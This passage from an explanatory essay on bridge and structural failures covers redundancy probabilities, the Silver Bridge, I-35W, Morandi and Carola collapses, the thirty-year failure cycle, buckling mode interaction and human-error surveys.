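When p is small, this is close to N × p. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a structure with 100 such parts has a nearly 1 in 100 chance of failing, so the structure can be much less reliable than any of its parts.

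Now give each part a partner that can carry the whole load alone. The structure falls only if both members of some pair fail. If q is the chance that the second member fails given that the first one does, each pair fails with chance p × q, and the structure with chance

1 − (1 − pq)^N

If the bars fail independently, q equals p, and the improvement is enormous. But adjacent steel bars usually come from the same mill and are exposed to the same weather. If corrosion has weakened one enough to break it, the other is probably weak too, so q may be far larger than p.

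| Arrangement, with p = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 100 parts, all essential | about 1 in 100 |
| 100 pairs, independent failures | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 pairs, q = 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 pairs, q = 1 | about 1 in 100 |

In the last row the partners always fail together, and the structure is no safer than without them. When every part is essential, a shared cause lowers the risk instead. If weak parts tend to occur in the same few bridges, fewer bridges have any, and the chance of collapse is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^N.

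The formula for pairs also assumes that one member can carry the load of both. If it can't, a second member is only another essential part.

### Two bars in each link

The Silver Bridge hung from two chains, one on each side of the road. Each link was a pair of eyebars like those at Quebec, joined to the next link by a pin 11 inches thick that passed through the holes in their ends. Griggs (2022) reports in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* that the engineer J. E. Greiner had planned ordinary wire cables. The American Bridge Company, which built the bridge, persuaded him and the owner that a chain of its new heat-treated steel would be safe and cheaper.

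The new steel had an elastic limit of 75,000 pounds per square inch and broke at 105,000. The design allowed a maximum stress of 50,000, for a safety factor of 1.5 against permanent stretching and 2.1 against breaking. Because the steel was so strong, each link needed only two bars. Earlier chain bridges had used more. The same company's bridges over the Allegheny River in Pittsburgh alternated between eight and nine bars per link, and a bridge at Florianópolis in Brazil had four.

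If one of n bars breaks and the others share its load equally, the stress in each rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). Starting from the highest stress the design allowed, this gives:

| Bars per link | Stress after one breaks (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 67,000 |
| 9 | 56,000 |

If one bar broke in a fully loaded chain with two bars per link, the other would stretch permanently and come within 5 percent of breaking, even without the jolt of a sudden fracture. With nine bars per link, losing one would raise the stress in the rest by only an eighth.

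*Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the Silver Bridge failed. Eyebar 330 cracked through the lower side of one eye, the upper side tore, and the bar came off its pin. The other bar in the pair then slipped off the same pin without breaking, and the chain parted. The towers stood on rocker seats that let them tilt, so they could not stay upright without the chain. Of the 37 vehicles on the bridge, 31 fell with it, and 46 people died.

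The NTSB concluded that a third bar in each link might have prevented the disaster. The links were at most 55 feet long and the suspended spans totalled 1,460 feet, so the chains had more than 100 bars, and losing any one of them could have had the same result.

### A crack inside the joint

John Bennett, a metallurgist at the National Bureau of Standards, examined the broken eye for the government. His *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material from the Point Pleasant, W. Va. Bridge* describes two very different fractures. Along much of the lower break, the paint was intact to within a sixteenth of an inch of the edge, which means the steel had hardly stretched. On the upper side, the metal had thinned and the paint had flaked off. Bennett inferred that the lower side broke first and the upper side then tore from overload.

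A small fan-shaped area near one corner of the lower break had a dark grey oxide under the red rust that covered the rest of the break. It was an old crack that extended about 0.11 inch in from the surface of the hole. Bennett found several more cracks nearby. Most appeared to have started at corrosion pits, although many deep pits had no cracks.

Steel in a corrosive environment can crack under steady tension (stress corrosion) or repeated loading (corrosion fatigue). Both processes had made the crack grow, but the evidence could not show which had contributed more. According to The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330*, water could collect at the bottom of the eye, and manufacture had left high stresses in the steel.

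The crack would have made almost no difference to a strength calculation based on area. *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* (Bennett and Mindlin, 1973) gives the area of the lower side of the eye as 16 square inches. Treated as a half-disc with a radius of 0.11 inch, the crack covered about 0.02 square inches, or roughly a thousandth of that area. Bennett and Mindlin attributed the fracture to high local stress and the steel's low fracture toughness.

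Irwin's formula, K = Yσ√(πa), shows why such a small crack was enough. If the stress σ at the edge of the hole had reached the elastic limit of 75,000 pounds per square inch (about 517 N/mm²), a crack with a depth a of 2.8 millimetres and Y = 1 would have had a K of about 48 MPa√m. The wartime ship plates where cracks started had a toughness of roughly 45 MPa√m, so steel no tougher than that would have broken.

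As on the ships, twice as much steel would have allowed a crack four times as large, here a little under half an inch deep. The bridge would have lasted longer, perhaps by many years, but the crack would still have been growing on the inside of a hole filled by a pin, where nobody could see it. Inspectors judged the bridge safe in 1955, 1961 and 1965. According to the NTSB, no method available at the time could have found the flaw without taking the joint apart.

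When Greiner designed the bridge in 1927, engineers also did not know that stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue could occur in such steel in ordinary rural air. A court later ruled that West Virginia's highway department could not have foreseen the collapse. The ruling is reasonable about the crack, but engineers did not need to know about stress corrosion to ask what would happen if an eyebar broke. The owners of a sister bridge upstream at St. Marys closed and demolished it because nobody could guarantee that it was free of similar cracks.

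### Inspection and tougher steel

The collapse led Congress to require national inspection standards, which the Federal Highway Administration adopted in April 1971. Inspectors had to examine bridges with spans over 20 feet every two years, and more often if the risk was higher. The NTSB also asked for research on which bridge steels were prone to slow crack growth, how large a crack each could tolerate, and how to find such cracks in a standing bridge.

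In 1978 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials published a fracture control plan for nonredundant steel members. It required tougher steel, tested at temperatures suited to the local climate, and set stricter rules for welding and shop inspection. The plan made the existing load path less likely to break but did not require a second one. In the series formula, this reduces p and leaves N unchanged.

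In 1983, a corroded joint failed on Connecticut's Mianus River Bridge, and a span fell, killing three people. The federal government then added close-up inspections of fracture-critical members. A 2022 revision of the rules replaced that term with "nonredundant steel tension member", or NSTM. An NSTM is a main steel member, wholly or partly in tension, whose failure could bring down all or part of a bridge because its load could not be carried by other members, the bridge as a whole, or separate pieces within the member. Inspectors must examine these members from within arm's length, normally at least every 24 months.

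Close inspection can be laborious. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *2025 NSTM Inspection Summary Report* (2025) describes an inspection of the hollow steel beams on top of three piers of one highway bridge. Inspectors unbolted the hatches and climbed inside, following the safety rules for confined spaces. But getting close is not always enough, and an inspector at arm's length from eyebar 330 would have seen only the outside of the joint.

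### Bridges that survived a fracture

Some bridges have lost a supposedly essential member and stayed standing. In 1977 one of the two main girders of the Neville Island bridge near Pittsburgh cracked through its bottom flange and web. The span stayed up, and a passing tugboat captain noticed the crack. In May 2021 an inspector found that a crack had nearly severed a steel tie in the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, which was carrying its usual traffic. Drone footage from 2019 showed the crack, but earlier inspections had not reported it.

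Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested a full-sized bridge with a 120-foot span and two steel box girders, a type that the rules classed as fracture-critical. With the weight of a heavy truck on the deck, they cut the bottom flange of one girder with explosives, and the girder sagged by less than an inch. They then extended the cut through most of the girder's sides, and it sagged by about 7 inches. In a final test, the damaged bridge carried about 360,000 pounds, roughly five times the weight of the standard design truck, before it collapsed.

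The concrete deck had carried load sideways to the intact girder. Designers usually analyze each girder separately and ignore this load sharing, so they can wrongly classify members as nonredundant. Current federal rules let owners show by detailed analysis that a bridge would survive losing a member.

These results do not extend to every bridge with the same label. If one of two girders breaks, a continuous concrete deck joined firmly to both can transfer load to the other, but no deck can carry the load of a broken eyebar chain. The researchers also broke one girder of an otherwise sound bridge, so their tests do not show how a bridge would behave if corrosion had weakened both girders.

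### I-35W: plates at half the required thickness

On 1 August 2007 the bridge carrying Interstate 35W over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed during the evening rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring 145, according to MPR News' *NTSB releases final report on 35W bridge collapse* (2008). The steel truss bridge had opened 40 years earlier. Flat steel sheets called gusset plates held the truss members together at each joint. The load had no other path around most of these joints, so those joints were as essential as the members they connected.

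American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse* reports that the gusset plates at eight of the 112 joints were half as thick as they needed to be. The NTSB traced this to a design error by the firm Sverdrup & Parcel and found that the bridge failed at the U10 joints. Later work, including a thicker deck, had made the bridge heavier. On the day of the collapse, a contractor had parked equipment and piled sand and gravel on the centre span for a concrete pour that evening.

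A plate of half the required thickness has roughly half the required strength, depending on how it fails. Since the required strength includes a safety factor of around 2, the plates could only just carry their expected load, and for 40 years the actual load was evidently lower than that. The safety factor had compensated for a large design error, as it did in the Hyatt Regency's rods. But the people who added weight to the bridge did not know that the error had used up the reserve.

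To check whether an old bridge could take more weight, engineers used a load rating, which compares the present strength of the bridge's members with their loads and gives the traffic it can safely carry. The ratings left out gusset plates, and inspectors paid them little attention. ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* reports that the NTSB called this "generally accepted practice" among federal and state officials. Leaving gussets out seemed harmless because designers normally made them stronger than the members they joined. It was harmless if the designer had followed that rule, but a rating based on the members alone could not show whether this was the case.

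Regular inspection could not easily catch the omission either. Inspectors look for rust, cracks and other changes, and a plate that has always been too thin may show none of them. In this case, photographs taken years before the collapse showed that the plates at U10 had bowed, but the NTSB found that inspectors had no guidance on distorted gusset plates. It also criticised the firm and government reviewers for checking the original design poorly. It urged the federal government to make the owners of similar bridges calculate the strength of every structural element, including gussets. The Federal Highway Administration issued advice on gusset plates in January 2008.

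### The Morandi Bridge: steel hidden in concrete

The Morandi Bridge carried a motorway over a valley in Genoa, Italy. On 14 August 2018, in heavy rain, one of its towers and a 210-metre section collapsed. Dezeen's *Italy's former head of motorways sentenced to 12 years* reports that vehicles dropped 45 metres to the riverbed. The collapse killed 43 people.

Its designer, Riccardo Morandi, had supported the deck at each of the three main towers with only four stays, sloping ties from the top of the tower to the deck. Many later bridges of this kind have dozens of thinner stays, so engineers can replace one while the others hold the deck. At Genoa, losing one stay would leave a corner of the deck unsupported. Morandi also enclosed the steel in the stays in concrete to protect it from the weather, so inspectors could not see it.

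Each stay contained hundreds of steel strands, so it could easily withstand the loss of one, but the strands ran side by side in the same concrete. If water and salt reached one strand, they were likely to reach its neighbours, so the chance q that a second strand would fail after the first was high. A stay with twice the steel it needs has no reserve once corrosion has removed half of that steel.

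Court-appointed experts concluded in December 2020 that the collapse began near the top of a stay on the south side of pier 9, one of the bridge's towers, where corrosion had eaten away much of the steel. The corrosion had started early in the bridge's life and never stopped. The experts said that proper checks and maintenance would very probably have prevented the collapse. In the early 1990s the operator had added external steel cables to the stays of another tower, but not to those of pier 9.

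Some early studies considered whether the collapse started with a failure of the deck. Another theory was that a steel coil had fallen from a truck and struck the bridge. The court's experts rejected the coil theory and found no cause apart from the condition of the structure. Consultants for Autostrade per l'Italia, the company that operated the motorway, blamed a hidden construction defect at the top of the stay, which they said had left the steel exposed.

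A defect and corrosion could both have contributed, since a gap in the concrete would let in water, which would corrode the steel and weaken the stay. The practical disagreement is over whether the operator could have found the damage in time. Genoa differs from the Silver Bridge here because engineers in the 1960s already knew that steel in damaged concrete corrodes, and Morandi himself warned in 1979 that sea air and pollution were damaging the bridge. The operator also knew from repairs at the other tower that stays of this type could deteriorate badly.

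On 16 July 2026, after 284 hearings, a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. Genova24's *Crollo del ponte Morandi, la sentenza* (2026) reports that Giovanni Castellucci, who headed Autostrade from 2005 to 2019, received 12 years in prison. The prosecution had asked for 18 and a half. Autostrade's former head of maintenance received 11 years. According to Radio Senise Centrale's *Processo Ponte Morandi, condanna a 12 anni per Castellucci* (2026), a former ministry official responsible for supervising motorway concessions received five years.

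The ruling, which Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, Castellucci condannato a 12 anni* reprints, convicts all 32 of negligently causing the collapse and of different forms of negligent homicide. Most reports give 25 acquittals, but Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) lists 24, plus one case that ended when the defendant died.

The convictions are not final. Castellucci's lawyer has said he will appeal, and the chief prosecutor plans to challenge the court's decision not to apply an aggravating factor for breaches of workplace safety law. The judges have until 12 January 2027 to publish their reasons, according to l'Adige's *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza*. Until they do, nobody outside the court can say which account of the collapse they accepted or what they think the operator should have noticed.

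### The Carola Bridge: cracks without a warning

At about three in the morning on 11 September 2024, part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden, Germany, fell into the Elbe. Nobody was hurt. The bridge, opened in 1971, had three parallel decks, and about 100 metres of the one that carried trams, cyclists and pedestrians collapsed. TAG24's *Chronologie* reports that workers had renovated the other two decks between 2019 and 2024 and were due to start on this one in 2025.

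The decks were prestressed concrete, in which stretched steel tendons squeeze the concrete so it does not crack when it bends. The city commissioned a report from Steffen Marx, a bridge engineer in Dresden. According to TAG24's *Nach Einsturz der Carolabrücke*, he found that the tendons had failed through stress corrosion cracking caused by hydrogen. The hydrogen enters the steel and makes it brittle, so cracks can grow under a steady pull. The tendons can break one after another inside the concrete with little sign on the surface.

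The deck had many tendons, but they were made of the same type of steel, and the damage affected a large share of those at the break. As at Genoa, having many tendons gave less protection than it seemed to.

In July 2026 Dresden's prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation against the mayor or the head of the building department over the collapse of the Carola Bridge. Deutschlandfunk's *Dresden* (2026) reports that they found no sign of a crime and no breach of duty by anyone else. TAG24 concludes that nobody could have predicted the collapse. That is probably true with the inspection methods the city used, but microphones fixed to the concrete can pick up the sound of a tendon breaking. The city had not planned such monitoring for the Carola Bridge but now uses it on another bridge, in Budapester Straße.

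## Why larger and leaner designs bring out new failure modes

The Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges each collapsed after engineers extended a successful type of bridge beyond earlier experience. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977) that this happens repeatedly. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they examined 143 accidents and identified a series of major bridge failures that followed this pattern.

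In the early, small examples of a bridge type, some effect has so little influence on strength or stability that the design method can safely ignore it. The bridges stand, and engineers use the same method for longer and lighter ones. The neglected effect grows with each step, while designers forget the method's assumptions and limits. Eventually it causes a bridge to collapse. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" rather than any failure to provide the strength that accepted methods required.

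| Year | Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | Wind load |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Compression members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind-driven oscillation |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Imperfect plates buckled |

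The Dee Bridge fits the argument well. Henry Petroski, a Duke University engineer and historian who developed Sibly and Walker's ideas, describes it in American Scientist (2004). Founders seldom cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so builders joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The Dee spans, at almost 100 feet, were the longest of this kind. The government's inspector disliked the design but approved it in 1846, largely because so many similar bridges seemed to work. Engineers thought the ties gave extra strength, but they put more compression and bending into the beams.

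The Tay Bridge fits this pattern less well. It was the longest bridge in the world, but engineers had already built spans as long as its own. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and a later study of photographs suggests that repeated loading had broken some of its fastenings. Such errors in load estimates and construction could also have destroyed a bridge of ordinary size.

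Firth's *Learning from history* describes box girders as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so their designers had less time to forget the basis of their methods.

### Thirty years between failures

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If such failures occurred at random at the same average rate, only about 6 percent of gaps would last between 28 and 33 years, so four in a row would be extremely unlikely. The regularity therefore comes either from a real cycle or from how the cases were chosen.

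Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion, not as a serious finding. Sibly had chosen the first four cases for his doctoral thesis because they were dramatic collapses of large metal bridges, and he and Walker pointed out the regular spacing in a later article, so he may not have picked them to fit a cycle. But "dramatic" and "large" are loose criteria, and there were many other failures to choose from. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists about a dozen for 1967 to 1969 alone.

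Two omitted failures matter more than the total. The Hasselt bridge, which had welded joints, broke through brittle fracture in 1938. The Silver Bridge, which had only two bars per link, fell in 1967 through a kind of cracking that its designers could not have known about. Both used a leaner form of construction and failed through a new type of behaviour. Including them makes the gaps between failures after Quebec 31, 2, 27 and 3 years.

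The cycle has not predicted the next failure well either. In 1993 Petroski expected a collapse around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which sloping cables run directly from towers to deck. No such collapse happened. He then proposed two footbridges that had swayed sideways as the failures instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their steps, and designers had ignored this force because it had never mattered on shorter, stiffer footbridges. The Paris bridge swayed on its opening day even though engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat.

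The footbridges are good examples of a neglected effect becoming decisive, but neither fell down. Counting them as successes for the forecast means widening the definition of failure after the forecast had missed. The predicted date is also loose. Petroski told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that the 2007 collapse in Minneapolis "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because undersized gusset plates were not a new type of behaviour.

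Two later failures of cable-stayed bridges do not support the forecast either, because record spans did not cause them. *When Good Engineering Ideas Go Wrong* (Herauf, 2017) describes the Nipigon River Bridge in Canada, which closed less than two months after opening in 2015 because part of it had shifted by more than two feet. Plates in a connection had twisted in the cold and pried out their bolts. The Morandi Bridge fell in 2018 because its steel had corroded.

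Sibly and Walker suggested that lessons get lost between one generation of engineers and the next. This could explain why engineers forget, but not why they would all forget at regular intervals, since new engineers join the profession every year. The argument about scale doesn't depend on this cycle, and it has better support from mechanics.

### How one effect overtakes another

Galileo began *Two New Sciences* with large ships and obelisks that broke even though their builders had copied the proportions of smaller ones, as Petroski recounts in an article for AISC (2006). A beam supported at both ends shows why.

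Multiply the length, width and depth of the beam by k. Its weight grows with its volume, k³, and acts over a distance k times as long, so the bending moment grows by k⁴. The beam's resistance to bending depends on its width times the square of its depth, which grows by k³. The stress from its own weight therefore grows by k⁴/k³ = k, in proportion to length. For a solid rectangular beam the stress is

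σ = ¾ × γ × (L/d) × L

where γ is the weight of the material per unit of volume, L is the length and d is the depth. Copying the proportions keeps L/d the same, but the final L still grows.

If traffic weighs the same per square metre of deck, its total weight grows by a factor of k² and its bending moment by k³, so the stress it causes, unlike the stress from the beam's own weight, doesn't change. Suppose a 20-metre beam has a stress of 20 N/mm² from its own weight and 80 N/mm² from traffic, and its steel yields at 250 N/mm².

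| Length (metres) | Stress from own weight | Stress from traffic | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 160 | 160 | 80 | 1.04 |

An engineer who ignored the weight of a 20-metre beam would be wrong by only a fifth. At 80 metres the beam's weight matters as much as the traffic, and at 170 metres the steel yields.

Bridge designers know about self-weight and can add depth to compensate, so an effect that nobody calculates is more dangerous. Suppose designers keep the calculated safety factor at 2 for every length, while the ratio of strength to load for an unmodeled failure mode is 10 at 20 metres and halves whenever the length doubles. That ratio is 5 at 40 metres, 2.5 at 80 and 1.25 at 160. These bridges all stand, and each adds to confidence in the method. If the next bridge is 200 metres long, the ratio falls to 1 and the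 bridge is on the point of collapse, although its recorded safety factor is still 2.

Making a bridge narrower or lighter can also expose it to new failure modes. The span at Tacoma was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio at the George Washington Bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 at the George Washington. Lengthening a span without widening it makes it twist more slowly, which lowers the wind speed at which flutter begins. *LABC's Lighter, bigger, taller, longer* reports that SCOSS, a British committee on structural safety, defines a structure as large if its dimensions bring in poorly understood effects or make secondary effects troublesome, rather than if it exceeds a set length.

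### Designing two modes to fail together

Engineers can also create a new failure mode by making a design very efficient. For example, widening a hollow square column made from a fixed amount of steel makes it harder to bend, and the load at which it buckles overall rises with the square of the width. But the walls become thinner, and the load at which they buckle locally, in short ripples, falls with the fourth power of the width. The column fails at the smaller of these two loads, which is greatest when they are equal, so a designer who wants the most strength from the steel will make both modes occur together.

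The British engineers J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt warned in the 1970s that this kind of optimization can be dangerous. Their argument builds on that of the Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter, who studied what happens just after a structure buckles. A flat plate held along its edges can carry more load after buckling, so a small dent hardly matters. A simple slender column carries roughly the same load. Some structures, including many thin shells, carry less, and a small flaw in their shape can make them collapse far below the calculated load. Engineers usually call this dependence of the buckling load on flaws in shape "imperfection sensitivity" (Bushnell, 2011).

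Two fairly harmless kinds of buckling can combine into a harmful one. *Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004) describes an early model by the engineer A. van der Neut, a column of two flat plates, or flanges, joined by webs that do little except hold them together. Each flange can carry more load after it buckles, and the column can carry about the same load after it buckles as a whole. But at certain ratios of the local and overall buckling loads, the column becomes sensitive to imperfections.

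A simplified calculation shows why. Let P_c be the load at which a perfect column would buckle both locally and overall, let h be the distance between the flanges, and let e be a slight bow in the middle. Under a load P the bow grows to e/(1 − P/P_c), which shifts force towards the flange on the inside of the curve. That flange carries

(P/2) × [1 + (2e/h) / (1 − P/P_c)]

and buckles when this reaches P_c/2. Writing p for P/P_c, this happens when

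(1 − p)² = (2e/h) × p

A flat plate that has just buckled keeps only about 40 percent of its stiffness against further compression. With one flange weakened this much, the column can carry only about 0.6 P_c before it buckles as a whole, so it collapses if it is already carrying more.

Suppose the column is 50 times as long as h and the bow is a thousandth of the column's length. Then 2e/h is 0.1 and p is 0.73, so a bow that most people could not see reduces the column's strength by 27 percent. Straightening the column helps less than one would expect, because for small bows the loss grows roughly with the square root of e. Reducing the bow to a quarter of its size still leaves a loss of 15 percent.

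The same calculation works for columns of slightly different widths that have the same amount of steel and the same bow. Loads are given as percentages of P_c.

| Width | Load if perfect | Load with bow | Strength lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% narrower | 64 | 61 | 4% |
| 5% narrower | 90 | 75 | 17% |
| Both modes together | 100 | 73 | 27% |
| 5% wider | 82 | 66 | 19% |

These figures assume that the metal stays elastic and that the inner flange weakens along its whole length at once, which exaggerates the loss. They also leave out dents in the flanges, which would increase the loss. The loss is greatest where the two modes coincide, and the lecture slide *interaction of local and general buckling* gives the same result for stiffened plates. But the optimized column is still much stronger than the narrow one and almost as strong as the best in the table. Byskov notes that the "naive" design,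 with both modes at the same load, may still be the best, and that some early studies overestimated the sensitivity.

The main danger is therefore trusting the calculated strength. A safety factor of 1.67 would cover the 27 percent loss and leave a factor of about 1.2, but an additional 25 percent error in the load would use up the rest. The designer listed the correct load for each of the two buckling modes but did not consider their combination, which caused the column to fail.

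Real structures also behave this way. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels that they had designed with software based on simple buckling theory. Interaction between buckling modes contributed to the final failure of all five. The loss of strength can be much larger than in the worked example. D. T. Wright estimated in the 1960s that a lattice dome in Bucharest had failed at about 40 percent of the buckling load calculated for a perfect dome.

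In shells, buckling modes can coincide even if nobody optimizes the design. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* that tubes such as wind-turbine towers vary widely in strength because they have many buckling modes at nearly the same load.

### Surplus that nobody knew they needed

Optimization makes a structure lighter by removing material that isn't needed to resist any failure mode the designers calculated. This can weaken the structure against exactly the modes they left out, even though optimization doesn't search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

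Suppose a steel plate is 12 millimetres thick and has a safety factor of 3 against yielding. The code requires only 2, so a designer reduces the thickness to 8 millimetres. The plate also has a buckling mode that nobody checked, which occurs at a load proportional to the cube of the thickness. If that load was 3 times the expected load before the change, it is now 3 × (8/12)³, or about 0.9, times the expected load. The documents show a plate that exactly meets the code, but it will buckle under its expected load.

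The surplus had protected the plate only by accident. But a part that looks like surplus sometimes has a purpose that people have forgotten. A NASA article (2013) describes how John Roebling used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and diagonal steadying cables to control movement in the wind. Twentieth-century designers considered these cables redundant and left them out.

Designers and code writers can also lower the safety factor itself. In a passage quoted in Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, Petroski writes that they do this when familiar structures have gone for a long time without unexplained failures and the factor comes to seem unnecessarily high, then raise it again after an accident. Lowering it is reasonable if the lack of failures comes from accurate knowledge of loads and materials, but not if surplus strength was making up for something missing from the analysis.

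### Most larger designs have stood

Engineers can reasonably reply that most scaled-up designs do not collapse. Sibly and Walker studied accidents, so their sample cannot show how often longer or lighter bridges fail, which would require counting the ones that stood. Petroski himself accepts, in Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, that bridge failures are not very common and that one major failure every thirty years is no indictment of engineers.

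Cable-stayed bridges are the best evidence for the reply. Their early designers meant them for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and by 2006 new designs exceeded that. The longer bridges did behave unexpectedly. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, cables 10 inches thick swung sideways by as much as 4 feet. Engineers fitted dampers there and on other bridges, which reduced the movements to acceptable levels.

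Petroski thought this success had made engineers too confident that they could fix such problems after construction. His concern is reasonable, because a visible warning helps only if people act on it. Several suspension bridges had moved in the wind before Tacoma Narrows, including the Thousand Islands Bridge, whose oscillations Sibly and Walker called potentially destructive. Buckling may give much less warning than a swinging cable. According to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*, the span at Milford Haven suddenly buckled over a support during construction and killed four people.

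Refusing to build anything larger would also have drawbacks. Othmar Ammann, who helped investigate the Tacoma collapse, wrote that structures of a new magnitude raise problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that society must accept some failures in order to progress. More precise calculation of the known failure modes would not remove much of this risk. According to the blogger Happy Pontist (2010), Joachim Scheer concluded in his book *Failed Bridges* that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures he analyzed. Engineers had either never considered the possibility that led to the failure or made decisions that were rash in hindsight.

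## Human error and random variation as causes of collapse

A steel bar in a concrete beam may be too weak because its batch of steel was slightly below average strength, or because somebody specified the wrong bar. The first cause is random variation, which engineers can measure and allow for when they choose a safety factor. The second is a gross error, meaning a mistake in design, construction or use that invalidates the assumptions of the structure's analysis. Surveys attribute most structural failures to error, but the probabilities used to develop modern design codes do not include it.

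Thoft-Christensen's typical figures for a structural steel are an average yield stress of 380 N/mm² and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25. If the values follow a bell curve, about one piece in 44 yields below 330 and one in 740 below 305. One of his examples of gross error is using 20-millimetre reinforcing bars where a beam needs 40-millimetre ones. A bar half as thick has a quarter of the cross-section, and so a quarter of the strength. For random variation to weaken a full-sized bar of this steel as much, its yield stress would have to fall to 95, more than 11 standard deviations below average, which in practice never happens. He therefore treats a gross error as a separate event that makes the usual probability model inapplicable, rather than as an extreme value within that model.

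### What the surveys counted

The best-known survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976), studied about 800 European failures from insurance records. An English account, *Lessons From European Failures* (Hauser, 1979), reports that few structures failed in use. Most failures began in the structure itself, through a combination of natural influences and mistakes in planning or construction. According to *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024), contractors made slightly more errors than structural engineers did, but the engineers' errors cost far more.

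Thoft-Christensen cites a study of 120 building failures that classified them by what the people involved lacked. It attributed more than 60 percent of the failures to inexperience, and found that a poor grasp of the relevant design concepts was the main cause in about half of all cases.

*Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) compared three Dutch databases with 741 cases in total. Their sources were a building-industry newspaper, a confidential system for reporting mistakes, and the awards of an arbitration institute for construction disputes.

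| | Newspaper | Confidential reports | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Main cause in design | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause in construction | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Human error of any kind | 83% | 100% | 93% |

The share of design errors varies fourfold across the collections, mainly because they get their cases in different ways. Building control officers and structural engineers sent in most of the confidential reports, often after finding a mistake on a drawing, and 84 percent of those cases involved no damage. About half of the newspaper's cases were full or partial collapses. Terwel and colleagues average the three sources and attribute about 35 percent of failures to design and 30 percent to construction, but these averages don't describe any actual group of buildings.

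They also attribute about 90 percent of failures to human error, a figure that needs similar care. The confidential system contributes 100 percent because it accepts only mistakes. The newspaper's 83 percent leaves out 128 cases, almost a third of the total, in which the type of error was unknown. Its share would be 57 percent if none of those cases involved an error and 88 percent if all of them did.

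The share also depends on what counts as an error. Some definitions that Ren collects require a departure from accepted professional practice. By that standard, the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was not an error, although random variation did not cause its collapse either. Another definition counts any planned action that fails to achieve its aim for reasons other than chance, which would include Tacoma. In an opinion article in STRUCTURE magazine (2015), the engineer Irfan Alvi calls all structural failure fundamentally human in origin, because structures obey physical laws and cannot make mistakes. His view is defensible, but it makes the share 100 percent by definition. The Dutch newspaper study classed some failures of stainless steel in swimming pools as *force majeure*, because it was not yet common knowledge in the profession that the steel was unsuitable there.

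### Why failures alone give no error rate

A survey of failures cannot show how often people make errors, because it misses most errors that do no harm. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 mistakes a year in Dutch construction, while their three collections together recorded fewer than 40 cases a year. Surveys also miss cases that people are reluctant to report. Duckenfield writes in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* that no engineer wants to admit an error that looks obvious in hindsight.

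The same problem affects claims about what makes errors likely. Only about 15 percent of the newspaper's cases involved an unusual design, and Terwel and colleagues conclude that complexity is not essential for failure. This is true, but it does not show that unusual designs are safe. If they made up 1 percent of all structures, for example, they would fail more than 17 times as often as ordinary ones. Terwel and colleagues make a related point about causes such as time pressure and poor communication, since nobody usually knows how common these are in successful projects.

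### Calculated and observed failure rates

Code writers choose safety factors with the help of a target probability of failure. The main European standard expresses its target as a reliability index β, where

P(failure) = Φ(−β)

and Φ(−β) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives the usual target as 3.8 over 50 years. This corresponds to a chance of about 7 in 100,000, or an average of 1.5 in a million per year. The target rises to 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences.

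For comparison, Ren cites an estimate that a building's chance of collapse is below 10 in a million per year. That upper bound is about seven times the calculated figure, so actual collapses could be several times more common than the target, or less common. Deaths are easier to count, and the Dutch newspaper reported three deaths of residents from structural failure in 17 years, or about one per 100 million residents per year. The acceptable limit for existing Dutch buildings is about a thousand times higher, at 1 in 100,000. *Human Errors and Structural Reliability* (Melchers, 1995) also describes the risk of death from structures in use as very low.

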